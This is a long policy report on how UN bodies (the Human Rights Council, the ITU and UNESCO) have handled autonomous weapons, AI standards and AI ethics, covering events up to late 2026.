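The Council debated the report on 30 May 2013. Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* reports 24 participating states, while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* lists 20. No state opposed further discussion, and only Britain rejected a moratorium. The European Union wanted a UN arms control forum to take up the subject, and Brazil and France named the CCW.

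France chaired the CCW that year. On 11 November its ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, proposed a mandate for expert talks, and the parties adopted it four days later, as Gandenberger reported. This is the best documentary link between the two forums, since France was one of the two governments that proposed the move in May and then drafted the mandate in November.

Other evidence for the report's influence is weaker. UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* says the parties took their decision "following" Heyns's report, which establishes the order of events but not the cause. The lobbying that Angela Kane recalled for Carnegie Council concerned Heyns's separate report on armed drones for the General Assembly.

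Other things were also pushing governments towards talks. Human Rights Watch published the first detailed NGO report on the weapons in November 2012, and the Pentagon issued its directive two days later. The campaign launched in April 2013, a week before Heyns's report became public. In *Our first year of campaigning*, the campaign claimed much of the credit for drawing attention to the weapons, but it also said the CCW made its decision partly because Geneva's disarmament diplomats did not want the convention to become as moribund as the Conference on Disarmament, which had done no substantive work since 1997.

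Alston made a similar proposal from the same post in 2010, when there was no campaign and no American policy to react to, and no expert talks followed. Heyns's report gave governments an occasion on which they had to take a position, and it probably led the CCW to decide sooner. Without the campaign, and without France in the chair, it might not have led to expert talks either.

### What the weapons talks left behind

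Governments took up Heyns's subject but adopted neither of his main proposals. The High Commissioner's panel never met, and the Council did not call for a moratorium. Sweden had said it would put his recommendations into a Council resolution in 2014, but the CCW held its first expert meeting before the Council's June session opened.

Heyns welcomed the CCW's mandate but asked the Council to "remain seized" of the subject (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2014). One reason for the Council to stay involved, according to Human Rights Watch (2015), was that governments would also use autonomous weapons for riot control, border control and other policing, where the weapons were perhaps even more likely to break human rights law than the laws of war.

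In 2017 Heyns joined the Human Rights Committee, the 18 experts who monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. More than 170 states are parties to the covenant, including the United States and Russia. In *General Comment 36* (2018), its interpretation of the right to life, the committee concluded that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons, in war or in peace, unless they have established that using them complies with that right.

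Heyns then led the drafting of *General Comment 37* (2020), on peaceful assembly, in which the committee held that police must never use fully autonomous weapons against an assembly. The CCW's mandate does not cover this use. The prohibition can be traced to Heyns's warning to the Council about the same danger seven years earlier. General comments are not binding in themselves, and the United States has long denied that it must follow them. But a lawyer who challenges police use of such a weapon can cite this one in court as an authoritative reading of a treaty that does bind the state.

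Human rights law has also taken language from the weapons debate. In November 2015 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, interpreting the African Charter's right to life, wrote that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets should be subject to "meaningful human control". Article 36 had proposed that phrase to the CCW's delegates eighteen months earlier. By Article 36's own account, though, campaigners had already called for it outside the CCW, at briefings alongside the Human Rights Council in May 2013.

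### The Council returns to military technology

In September 2022 six states, led by Austria and Panama, brought the Council a draft resolution, *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain*. None of the six was a Council member at the time, but non-members can sponsor texts. The draft stressed that "the human element remains central in the use of force", warned that biased data could reproduce discrimination, and asked the Advisory Committee for a study by 2025. The GGE chair's 2018 summary had used nearly the same words about the human element, and Austria took part in both forums, so the sponsors may well have taken the phrase from the GGE.

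In its *General Comments by India* (2022), India objected that the subject was "extraneous" to the Council's mandate and already under discussion in the CCW, and that the Council should not duplicate that work. India gave its fullest reasons to the Advisory Committee in its *Statement by India* (2024). It argued that humanitarian law, not human rights law, applied in the military domain because humanitarian law balances humane treatment against military necessity. It added that the technologies also had beneficial uses and that the Council should not prejudge the outcome of talks elsewhere. India repeated its main objection in September 2025, when the finished study reached the Council.

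Part of this argument is sound. Military lawyers judge attacks under humanitarian law, and few of them work at the Council. But in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice rejected the claim that human rights law stops applying in war. It found that the right to life still applies, and that the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary. The resolution's sponsors similarly called the two bodies of law "complementary and mutually reinforcing". Austria (2025) later described the work of the GGE and the Council as fully complementary.

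India had also proposed the 2013 wording that tied the CCW talks to that convention's purposes. Together, its two positions would leave the questions that the CCW set aside without a forum. India's statements are unusually direct evidence for displacement, because India gave the existing talks as its reason for keeping a subject out of another body. But the attempt failed, and the Council adopted the resolution on 7 October 2022. The adoption was unanimous according to ECNL's *UN HRC 51* (2022), since India objected but did not force a vote. In the CCW, one such objection could have ended the proposal.

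The study drew on a wider group than usually contributes to the weapons talks. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Military Technologies and Human Rights* (2023) was a joint submission with the Danish Institute for Human Rights on behalf of national institutions in 24 countries. The NGO Privacy International stressed in its *PI submission on human rights implications of new and emerging technologies* how blurred the line between military and civilian technology had become. The Third World Network reported that the February 2025 draft dealt with the whole life cycle of the technologies. In the final version, which the UN Human Rights Council received that autumn, the Advisory Committee defined the military domain to include security forces, so the study covers some uses that the CCW leaves out.

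There is little sign that the study affected the GGE talks, which were also held in Geneva. A year later the GGE adopted its set of elements, which no longer referred to international law as a whole, a reference that would have included human rights law.

### The High Commissioner's call for a treaty

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, became more insistent about autonomous weapons during 2026. In June he told the Council that the lethal autonomous weapons the UN had warned about were now a reality, and that drone strikes had killed more than 1,000 civilians in Sudan between January and May, according to Space War's *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'*. The Sudan figure covers all drones, including those with a human pilot. Türk also asked states to change their legal frameworks to require human control, the Bangladeshi news agency BSS reported.

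On Friday 13 November, three days before the CCW's review conference, Guterres called on states to agree urgently on a binding treaty. Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026) describes the two bans he proposed. One would cover autonomous weapons that target people, by design or in practice. The other would cover weapons whose functions and effects users cannot fully understand, predict, explain and control.

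The first ban resembles the ICRC's long-standing proposal. The second would have restored, in a stronger form, some of the language on predictability and explainability that the GGE had deleted from its text ten weeks earlier. The review conference adopted neither ban.

Türk and the United States argued from different premises. In a working paper of 4 November, quoted in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the United States argued that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate or excessively injurious, the CCW's traditional tests for banning a weapon. It added that autonomous functions could reduce the risks to civilians. Türk, like Heyns before him, held that a machine should never have the power to decide who lives. Evidence that a weapon is accurate addresses the CCW's tests but not Türk's objection, which is one reason why moving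 the subject between the forums changed the debate.

### Civilian AI

The Council has dealt with civilian AI through resolutions on new and emerging digital technologies and human rights, which it has adopted every two years since 2019. Each asks for further work. The 2021 resolution, for instance, led the High Commissioner's office to report on how technology companies apply the Guiding Principles and on human rights in technical standard-setting.

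The 2023 renewal concentrated on AI. Global Partners Digital (2023), an NGO that followed the negotiations, thought the discussion had moved from diagnosis towards substance and credited the sponsors, Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco, Singapore and South Korea. The text passed by consensus, but China, one of the two leading AI powers, dissociated itself from all of it without asking for a vote, according to The Wire's *From China to AI*, while India urged "incremental" steps.

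The 2023 resolution also asked for a map of everything the UN's human rights bodies had recommended on the subject. The High Commissioner's office delivered it in 2024, and WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 HRC Study Guide* (2025) reprints it. The map also identified gaps in what the bodies had covered. By then the Council, the office, the treaty committees and the special rapporteurs had all addressed AI, and the need for a map suggests they had done so without much coordination.

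The Council renewed the series again on 7 July 2025, without a vote, in *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025). In 2026 Irene Khan, the special rapporteur on freedom of expression, reported to the Council on governing online speech in the age of AI. The NGO GICJ summarised the risks as bias, manipulation of information, censorship and restrictions on speech.

The sharpest text came from the High Commissioner's office. In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights until adequate safeguards were in place. She wanted governments to ban applications that could not comply with human rights law. In *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), her office also urged states to stop using remote biometric recognition, such as live facial recognition, in public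 spaces until the authorities could show that it met privacy standards and had no significant accuracy or discrimination problems.

No government adopted a moratorium of that breadth. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest. It bans social scoring and the mass scraping of facial images, and restricts live facial recognition by police. But the European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, five months before Bachelet spoke, so its restrictions on biometric systems cannot have come from her call. Her office drew on the European debate, in which the EU's data protection authorities had already asked for a ban on facial recognition in public places.

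### Citations in laws and courts

The clearest citation of a UN human rights body in legislation is in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, which refers to *General Comment 25* (2021). In that document, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child explained how children's rights apply to the digital environment. The EU's legislators cited it to support the point that AI rules must take account of children's vulnerabilities. A preamble guides the interpretation of a law but creates no duties of its own. The reference still shows lawmakers outside the UN relying on a committee's reading of a treaty. There is less evidence of such reliance on most of the Human Rights Council's resolutions on AI.

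UN human rights experts have contributed to court cases more visibly through arguments than through texts. In 2019 Alston, by then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, submitted a brief to a Dutch court in a challenge to SyRI, a system the government had used in poorer neighbourhoods to combine personal data and flag people as possible welfare or tax cheats. In February 2020 the court in The Hague found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, and the system could no longer be used.

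The court based its decision on the European Convention on Human Rights, not on a UN text, and the Dutch organisations that brought the case might have won without Alston. But he had explained to the judges why digital surveillance of welfare claimants falls hardest on the poor, and the court agreed that the system risked unintended discrimination. There is no comparable ruling in which the Council's resolutions or the 2021 call for a moratorium clearly made a difference.

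### Weak enforcement and open doors

Critics of the Council point first to its membership. CIVICUS Lens' *System under strain* describes governments that systematically violate human rights winning seats and protecting each other from scrutiny. This problem matters less for the AI texts than for resolutions about particular countries, because the AI texts have rarely named anyone. But avoiding such disputes has also left the texts with few demands on any particular state.

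The absence of leading military powers is a more serious problem. The General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council in 2022, and the United States announced in February 2025 that it would no longer take part. But neither country left the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so the Human Rights Committee can still question both about AI when it reviews their records. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.

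Money is also short. In June 2025 the High Commissioner wrote to the Council's president about work affected by the UN's cash crisis, and the Council expressed concern (UN Geneva, 2025). At the next session, 33 of the 37 texts the Council adopted affected the budget. Another study on AI therefore competes for funding with investigations into killings and torture.

The Council's defenders can point to its openness to outside groups. The campaign against autonomous weapons made its first statement in any multilateral forum at the Council in 2013. By contrast, Kane noted that NGOs could not submit official papers to the CCW talks of 2017 and 2018 and had to circulate their papers informally. The Council's Advisory Committee invited written evidence from campaigners, companies and national human rights institutions before it drafted its study.

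Individuals can complain to the Human Rights Committee that a state has violated their rights under the Covenant, but only if the state has agreed to allow such complaints and they have exhausted its courts. Britain, China, India and the United States have not accepted the procedure. Where it applies, a person whom police wrongly identified by facial recognition could in principle bring a case, and the committee would have to apply the treaty to an actual AI system.

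## The International Telecommunication Union and AI

Unlike the human rights bodies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications and digital technology, has engineers who write technical specifications, many of them employed by the companies that build the equipment. Its member states did not give it a general mandate on AI until 2022, and they limited that mandate to AI related to telecommunications. ITU officials have since built more than a hundred AI activities. In late 2026 the United States, which had helped write the 2022 mandate, tried to cut it back.

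### Members, powers and fit

Governments founded the union in 1865 to link their telegraph systems. Its members now include 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations (ITU, 2026). Only the states decide what it does. Every four years they hold a plenipotentiary conference, where they adopt the ITU's plans, elect its leaders and can amend its constitution (ITU, 2026, slides). A council of 48 states supervises the work between conferences.

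The ITU divides its work among three sectors. One manages radio frequencies and satellite orbits under the Radio Regulations, a treaty that binds every member. Another helps poorer countries build networks. The standardisation sector writes technical standards, which are published specifications that makers and buyers follow, usually voluntarily. Its specialists meet in study groups, each with its own subject, where companies can propose and draft texts alongside governments.

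ITU delegates normally decide by consensus, but they can vote, so a single objector cannot block a resolution as one can in the CCW. How well the ITU otherwise suits AI depends on which part of AI is under discussion.

| Part of AI | Fit with the ITU | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI that runs telecoms networks | Good | Study groups already write the specifications that operators use |
| Skills and infrastructure in poorer countries | Good | The development sector does this work for other technologies |
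| Making AI systems work together securely | Partial | The engineers are there, but other standards bodies cover much of the same ground |
| Ethics | Poor | Most delegates come from telecoms ministries and regulators |
| Safety of the most capable models | Poor | The ITU cannot demand access to a company's models or inspect how it trains them |

### From a summit to a mandate

The ITU's AI work began in June 2017 with the first AI for Good summit in Geneva, where companies, researchers and UN agencies presented uses of AI against problems such as disease and hunger. The summit became annual and grew quickly. In July 2026 it ran in the same week as the ITU's forum on the information society, and the two events together drew more than 12,000 people from 177 countries, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). The UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance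 also met in Geneva that week. But AI for Good is closer to a trade fair than a negotiation, so large attendance is not evidence that it has produced norms.

A smaller project more plausibly influenced other bodies. In 2018 the ITU and the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a focus group on AI for health. ITU focus groups admit non-members and do preparatory work for standards, but cannot approve them. Doctors and engineers in this group worked on specific problems, such as skin lesions, tuberculosis and snakebite. They wanted a common benchmark for each, with test data that the developers had never seen, so that a health ministry could compare rival diagnostic programs on equal terms.

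The focus group finished in 2023, and the two agencies continued the work with the UN's intellectual property agency as the Global Initiative on AI for Health. That October, the WHO published guidance for medical regulators on AI, which a working group of the focus group had drafted. This counts as spillover, because health ministries look to the WHO and few follow the ITU. The WHO was a founding partner, though, so the focus group did not have to persuade an outside body to adopt the text. The WHO also supplied the medical knowledge that telecoms engineers lack.

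By then the ITU had a formal mandate. Canada and the United States submitted a draft, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), to the 2022 plenipotentiary conference in Bucharest, and European governments submitted another. Delegates merged the two into Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022). In it, they asked the ITU to use AI to make networks more efficient and to foster networks on which others can run AI, "within its mandate and core competencies". The preamble lists other organisations already working on AI, including UNESCO, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the joint committee of two standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The resolution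 does not contain the words "ethics", "governance" or "safety".

Two years later the ITU's standards assembly in New Delhi took up AI. Australia, Canada and the United States proposed a resolution on AI "in support of" telecommunications in *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector on AI technologies* (2024). The Asia-Pacific countries had a more ambitious draft, APT's *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector*, which aimed to ensure "safety and trustworthiness". A Chinese official led the work on it, with help from India, Malaysia and Iran. The resolution that ITU (2024) published has almost the same title as the Australian, Canadian and American draft. As late as 2024, then, Washington was shaping the ITU's AI mandate from inside and getting much of what it wanted.

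Poorer countries wanted practical help, and in 2025 Egypt led the negotiation of a resolution that directs the ITU's development sector to provide training and technical assistance. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* calls the resolution a "binding recommendation", which overstates its force, because such resolutions direct the ITU's own staff and create no duties for Egypt or anyone else.

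The ITU's AI programme grew faster than its mandate. In ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), the secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, told the council in March 2026 that a review had counted over 100 AI activities. Many fit easily within Resolution 214, such as study groups' work on AI that predicts call quality or balances the load on a network. Others fit less easily, such as a course on "AI governance in practice" in which participants, from 33 countries in the first edition, study ethics and law and draft five-year governance plans. The ITU also chairs, with UNESCO, the group of UN agencies that wrote ethical principles for the UN's own use of AI, and one of its advisory bodies is preparing a report that covers artificial general intelligence.

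The ITU's wider role had some basis in other instructions. In 2024, ITU staff wrote that a General Assembly resolution on AI had "amplified" their mandate, and the Assembly later gave the ITU a share in running the Global Dialogue. But the states that carefully drafted Resolution 214 could fairly complain that its text no longer described what the ITU was doing.

### How a standard gets from a proposal to a buyer

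The March 2026 report counts more than 470 AI standards "and related publications", including unfinished drafts. The ITU develops each standard in much the same way. A government or member company proposes a topic to a study group. If the group accepts it, an editor, often an employee of the proposing company, compiles a draft from members' contributions. When the group is satisfied with a technical text, the ITU posts it for a final four-week round of comments and approves it if nobody raises a substantive problem. Drafts with regulatory consequences go through a slower process in which the ITU formally consults governments.

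Most of the ITU's results on AI are dull but useful. In January 2026 it approved a standard for monitoring the AI that telecoms operators use to manage traffic and find faults. CADE's *ITU adopts standard for monitoring AI systems in telecom networks* (2026) explains that the models learn from past data and that operators need to know whether they stay accurate. This is a job for network engineers, and it is hard to name a better forum for it than the ITU.

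The ITU's study group on the environment produced a standard, dated February 2026, for measuring the environmental impact of AI systems. This standard went further into public policy. On 16 November, at the COP31 climate conference in Türkiye, the ITU and the conference presidency launched the Antalya AI Pledge, whose signatories promise to advance the assessment and reporting of AI's footprint with standardised methods. The ITU says that its new standard will support the pledge and that the partners will track progress every year until 2030. For now, the ITU is recommending its own standard in a pledge it helped to write. The standard will have changed conduct if companies report figures under it in 2027 and competitors can compare them.

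A more serious criticism concerns ITU standards on facial recognition. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported, from leaked drafts, that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the Chinese companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. One draft listed race and skin colour among the features that a system could store. Critics worried that the standards would favour these companies' products in Africa, the Middle East and Asia, where governments often adopt ITU standards as national policy because they lack the staff to write their own. The free-expression group Article 19 added that almost no experts on human rights or data protection attended the meetings.

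The charge has three parts, and the evidence for them is uneven. Chinese companies did write many of the proposals, but the ITU's procedure allows this, and firms from other countries could have done the same. In Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*, Arnaud Taddei of the American chipmaker Broadcom, who chairs the ITU's study group on security, laments that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. He advised looking at his friends in China, because "they have planned it, they have organized themselves".

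ITU standards may also have extra influence in poorer countries. Trade law adds to this influence because, under a World Trade Organization agreement, governments that regulate products should normally start from relevant international standards. A small country that adopts an ITU text is therefore legally safe, whereas one that writes stricter rules may have to justify them.

The claim that the standards then decided what governments bought is much weaker. Zimbabwe signed an agreement with the Chinese facial recognition company CloudWalk in 2018, and Uganda's police were buying a $126 million camera system from Huawei by August 2019. Both deals came before the leaked drafts became public, while the ITU was still discussing its text on facial recognition. They had more to do with price, credit and political ties than with standards. A standard could still help the same suppliers later by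 leading other buyers to ask for their formats. Public tenders that cite the ITU text and exclude competitors who don't meet it would be evidence of this, but the 2019 reporting identified none.

A specification that tells engineers how to store a person's race still involves a norm, because it presents the practice as an ordinary product feature. Delegates from a human rights body would probably have asked whether the system should store race at all. In a study group of video engineers, nobody is responsible for raising that question.

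### The split over the telecommunications treaty in 2012

Much of the suspicion of the ITU goes back to a conference in Dubai in December 2012, where governments met to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on telephone and other services that cross borders. The internet hardly existed as a public network when the treaty was written. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted the revision to give governments a larger role in the internet. The United States and its allies wanted to keep what they called the multi-stakeholder model, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments manage the network together.

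The ITU's secretary-general at the time, Hamadoun Touré, had assured governments that they would decide by consensus. Delegates softened much of the text over nearly two weeks, but they kept articles on security and unsolicited bulk messages, as well as a non-binding resolution on the internet. On the second-to-last evening, Iran called for a vote on a disputed phrase in the preamble about states' access to international networks. The phrase passed by 77 votes to 33, and the American delegation announced soon afterwards that it would not sign.

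Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did so at the conference. Most African and Arab states signed, along with Russia, China and Brazil. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, India and almost all of Europe did not. The revised treaty was meant to provide one set of rules, but it took effect in 2015 only for the states that joined it, and the others kept to the 1988 version.

Phone calls and the internet continued without major disruption because they run mostly on commercial contracts. But the split damaged the ITU's ability to write binding rules on anything new. The majority outvoted the countries that stayed out, but those countries were home to most of the big internet companies. This is the reverse of the CCW's problem, though the result is similar in that the states with the most influence over the technology are not bound.

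The quarrel continues, with some governments wanting to reopen the treaty and others wanting to stop reviewing it. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reports that an expert group has since reviewed the regulations, and that African countries proposed changes to the review process two days before the 2026 conference opened. A similar caution affects smaller texts. After the 2022 conference, the American business group USCIB was pleased that US negotiators had managed to "hold the line" against larger changes to a resolution on internet networks. Resolution 214 comes from the same conference, and its insistence on telecommunications seems to reflect its drafters' memory of Dubai.

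### The American proposal of October 2026

The United States began the latest round with a familiar argument. Its *Proposed updates to the ITU Strategic Plan (Resolution 71 Annex 1)* (2025), dated 31 December, did not focus on AI but called for a shorter strategic plan centred on the ITU's "core mission".

On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). In the same speech, he rejected international control of the technology as a "globalist scheme" (CNA, 2026, *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight*).

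Both ideas reached the ITU a month later. The plenipotentiary conference was due to open in Doha on 9 November, and on 25 October the ITU posted a batch of American papers. Most entries in the list, United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), identify the resolution concerned, but the entry for Addendum 10 has only a number. Anthony Rutkowski, a telecoms consultant, drew attention to it a week before the conference in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. The paper proposed three changes to Resolution 214:

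- replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence";
- remove references to shared concerns;
- prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics.

The aim behind the prohibition was older than the new name. Washington had for years wanted to limit the ITU to telecommunications, and the 2022 resolution it helped write already left out governance and ethics. But that resolution only omitted these subjects, so officials could still take them up when another UN body asked, as they had done. An outright ban would have put in doubt the governance course, the ITU's work on UN ethical principles and its share in running the Global Dialogue.

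There is a reasonable case for such a ban. Telecoms officials have no special expertise in ethics, UNESCO has already produced a recommendation on the subject, and a body that takes on too much may neglect the two billion people still offline. But the ban would have stopped work that governments, many of them poor, had asked for and could not easily get elsewhere.

The change of name is harder to defend. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems that far surpass people at almost everything, while Resolution 214 deals with software that, for example, decides how much power a phone mast needs at night. Hundreds of ITU documents use the established term, as do ISO, the OECD and national laws. A plenipotentiary resolution that departed from it would have given up a shared term and made its own references harder to follow. The new name has already spread a little outside the ITU.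 Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, used "military SI" in the headline of its report on the November talks between Trump and Xi.

There were five other proposals to amend Resolution 214: one each from the African Telecommunications Union, a group of European administrations, the Arab states and Australia, and a joint one from China, India and Viet Nam. Rutkowski called all of them modest. The United States had also moved away from its earlier partners. Canada co-sponsored the American draft in 2022, and Canada and Australia both did in 2024, but in 2026 Australia submitted its own proposal and the United States had no co-sponsors.

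### What the Doha conference adopted

The conference ended on 27 November. Governments agreed to expand the ITU's work on AI, according to Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026). The conference chair said delegates had reached consensus on their decisions. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed the Final Acts, which contain the resolutions.

The wording of the revised Resolution 214 was not public in early December. The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on the closing day but restricted access to authorised users, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The ITU published the 2022 Final Acts, so it will probably publish these too.

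Until then, the best guide is the closing summary relayed by Gibson (2026) in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*. The summary still uses the term "AI", so the ITU does not seem to have adopted the new name even in its own publicity. The agreed priorities are the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", international AI standards for more efficient and resilient networks, and help with skills for developing countries. Security, interoperability and standards are additions to what delegates asked of the ITU in 2022.

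The summary does not mention governance or ethics. The Americans might have obtained some or all of their prohibition, but the omission might equally mean nothing, because a summary of the 2022 text would not have mentioned them either. A ban would soon show in the ITU's work. The ITU had planned further editions of its governance course in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, and if it quietly drops them, a ban will fairly clearly be the reason.

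The meeting avoided a repeat of Dubai, whatever its text contains. Alexander (2026) goes further in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, arguing that the battles between democracies and authoritarian states over internet governance are fading. She has a stake in the story because she was the senior US career official on the transfer of the internet's address system from American oversight. She was also writing a week before the meeting ended, when the dispute over the 2012 regulations was still open. The ITU did not explain in its closing announcement how delegates had settled it.

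Her claim about cooperation is better supported. Bogdan-Martin, who is American, won a second term unopposed and with Washington's support, although she had overseen the expansion that the American paper was meant to reverse. The US government evidently wanted to stay in the ITU and run it, but limit its work on AI. It has been less patient with other UN bodies.

### A universal body or specialised ones

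The best argument for the ITU is its membership. Nearly every government belongs to it, including those of countries with no AI industry, and so do the companies that build their networks. Most of its standards are free to download, whereas ISO sells its own. The ITU also helps countries directly. In 2025 it trained 253 participants from 16 Asia-Pacific states in AI and standards, and with partners it is setting up AI clubs for schools in five African countries. It has mapped where mobile disaster alerts can't reach people in 33 countries, and is teaching regulators in Somalia and Madagascar to do the same.

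These services would be worth having even if they never produced a norm. They are also small. About sixteen people per country cannot staff a national standards office, and the secretary-general asked for more money in the report to the council. Still, an official who has learned how a study group works may attend the next one, which would begin to address the complaint that rich countries and large firms write the rules.

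Critics prefer specialised bodies. The Internet Society, an NGO that promotes an open internet, opposed proposals in 2026 to extend the ITU's remit to internet architecture and identifiers, arguing that technical and multi-stakeholder bodies already handle them. The same reasoning applies to AI. The joint ISO and IEC committee has had a subcommittee on AI since 2017, and companies can seek certification against its 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation. Engineers who work on internet protocols or mobile networks have their own organisations, where they can settle technical questions without diplomats. They also worry that governments will use technical texts for political control, which was a plausible concern in the case of facial recognition.

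Small firms and poor countries lack the time and travel money to take part in the specialised bodies, and large companies dominate those meetings too. In practice the choice is less stark than either side suggests, because the ITU works with ISO and IEC. Together they have built a database of more than 800 AI standards and technical publications, and the ITU's multimedia study group worked with the other two to write an image-coding standard that uses machine learning.

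The ITU's work on AI does not appear to have displaced work in other forums. ISO and IEC produced their main AI standards while the ITU was expanding its programme, and no government appears to have declined to work in one body because another was already active. Duplication is the likelier problem. For example, two bodies are now writing about the security of AI agents, and a ministry that can spare only one engineer has to choose which meeting to attend.

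The Doha elections slightly weakened the ITU's claim to speak for poorer countries. Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe lost the directorship of the development sector to Estonia's Nele Leosk. The other elected leaders come from the United States, Bahrain, Japan and France, so no African is among the five people who will decide how the ITU carries out its new instructions on AI skills.

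## UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI

Governments left ethics out of the ITU's 2022 mandate on AI, but UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had already taken up the subject. On 23 November 2021 its 193 members unanimously adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It had the support of more governments than any earlier text on AI ethics. Members are free to ignore it, though, and its most visible result is a programme of national assessments whose effect on law is uncertain.

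### Why an education agency wrote it

UNESCO has no engineers who build AI and no power over companies, but it has long worked on the ethics of science. Its members adopted a declaration on the human genome in 1997 and one on bioethics in 2005. Its standing commission on the ethics of science and technology studied AI in 2019. That November, the General Conference, where every member has a vote, asked for a recommendation within two years.

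Governments at the negotiations called UNESCO the right forum because of its almost universal membership, its experience with the ethics of science and its attention to human rights, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). Membership was probably the most important reason. The OECD, whose members are mainly rich countries, had published AI principles in 2019, and the G20 had borrowed them. Most African, Asian and Latin American governments took no part in writing either text.

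The mandate also kept some disputes out of the text. A few states, most persistently Iran, wanted it to condemn economic sanctions. Most delegations refused, arguing that sanctions were a matter of international law and security and therefore outside UNESCO's mandate.

UNESCO's constitution requires a two-thirds majority to adopt a convention, which binds the states that ratify it, but only a simple majority to adopt a recommendation, which is not binding. Members must put a recommendation before their competent authorities within a year and report periodically on what they have done about it, though reporting no action is enough to meet the reporting duty.

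### How governments changed the draft

In March 2020 UNESCO appointed 24 independent experts, who drafted the recommendation in six weeks and revised it after a public consultation. Forty-eight members then sent comments. Delegates from 102 states negotiated online in April and June 2021, and between those sessions they held 12 days of informal consultations on more than 300 amendments.

The chairman, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, persuaded delegates to discuss only substantive amendments, and he rejected amendments submitted after the deadline. A delegation that lost an argument could have its objection noted in the report. Russia did this seven times, on subjects from whistle-blowers to the term "gender diversity". In the General Conference, unlike in the CCW, the other members could have outvoted Russia, so it had little to gain by holding out.

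Russia did obtain one important change, wording that asks states to apply the recommendation "on a voluntary basis". Several delegations thought this was already obvious. The majority then used the wording to resist further softening, because they saw less need to weaken the provisions that followed if states would apply them voluntarily.

The draft that UNESCO sent to governments in September 2020 shows what else changed.

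| Subject | Experts' draft, September 2020 | Adopted text, November 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions made by algorithm | People have "the right to be aware" of them | People "should be fully informed" | Weaker |
| Grounds of discrimination | Sexual orientation and gender identity on the list | Neither on the list, which ends with "any other grounds" | Weaker |
| Rich countries' duty to poor ones | "Obligation of solidarity" | "Responsibility of solidarity" | Weaker |
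| Accountability | No reference to whistle-blowers in the main paragraph | Whistle-blowers' protection included | Stronger |
| Life-and-death decisions | A person makes the final decision | The same, extended to decisions that are hard to reverse | Stronger |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | No reference in the paragraph on proportionality | AI "should not be used" for either | Stronger |

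The experts had written in the language of rights, and some governments insisted on keeping to those listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which explains the first row. But the stronger provisions also date from the period when governments were commenting, so the need for consensus did not simply reduce the text to what the most reluctant state would accept.

### Social scoring, human decisions and impact assessments

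The sentence on social scoring closes paragraph 26 of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The rest of the paragraph sets conditions for any use of AI. The method has to be proportionate to a legitimate aim, respect human rights, suit its context and be based on rigorous science.

The recommendation says AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, but it is voluntary, so it prohibits neither, and it doesn't define either term. A government that scans faces at every railway station can reply that it is policing, not conducting mass surveillance. Journalists nonetheless reported the sentence as a ban, which VentureBeat's *AI Weekly UN recommendations point to need for AI ethics guidelines* described as explicit. South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* noted that Gabriela Ramos, who spoke for UNESCO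 on the guidelines, called such technologies invasive without naming any country or company. China, whose social credit schemes had made the issue familiar, joined the unanimous adoption, and the rapporteur recorded no Chinese reservation.

The European Commission proposed the European Union's ban on social scoring five days before UNESCO's intergovernmental talks opened, so the ban did not come from UNESCO. If there was any influence, the EU probably influenced UNESCO.

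The provisions on human decisions address an issue also debated in the weapons talks. Where a decision may be irreversible or a matter of life and death, "final human determination should apply", and as a rule people should not hand such decisions over to AI. Russia accepted both provisions in 2021, two years after objecting in the CCW to references to human control. It evidently expected the UNESCO text to constrain it very little.

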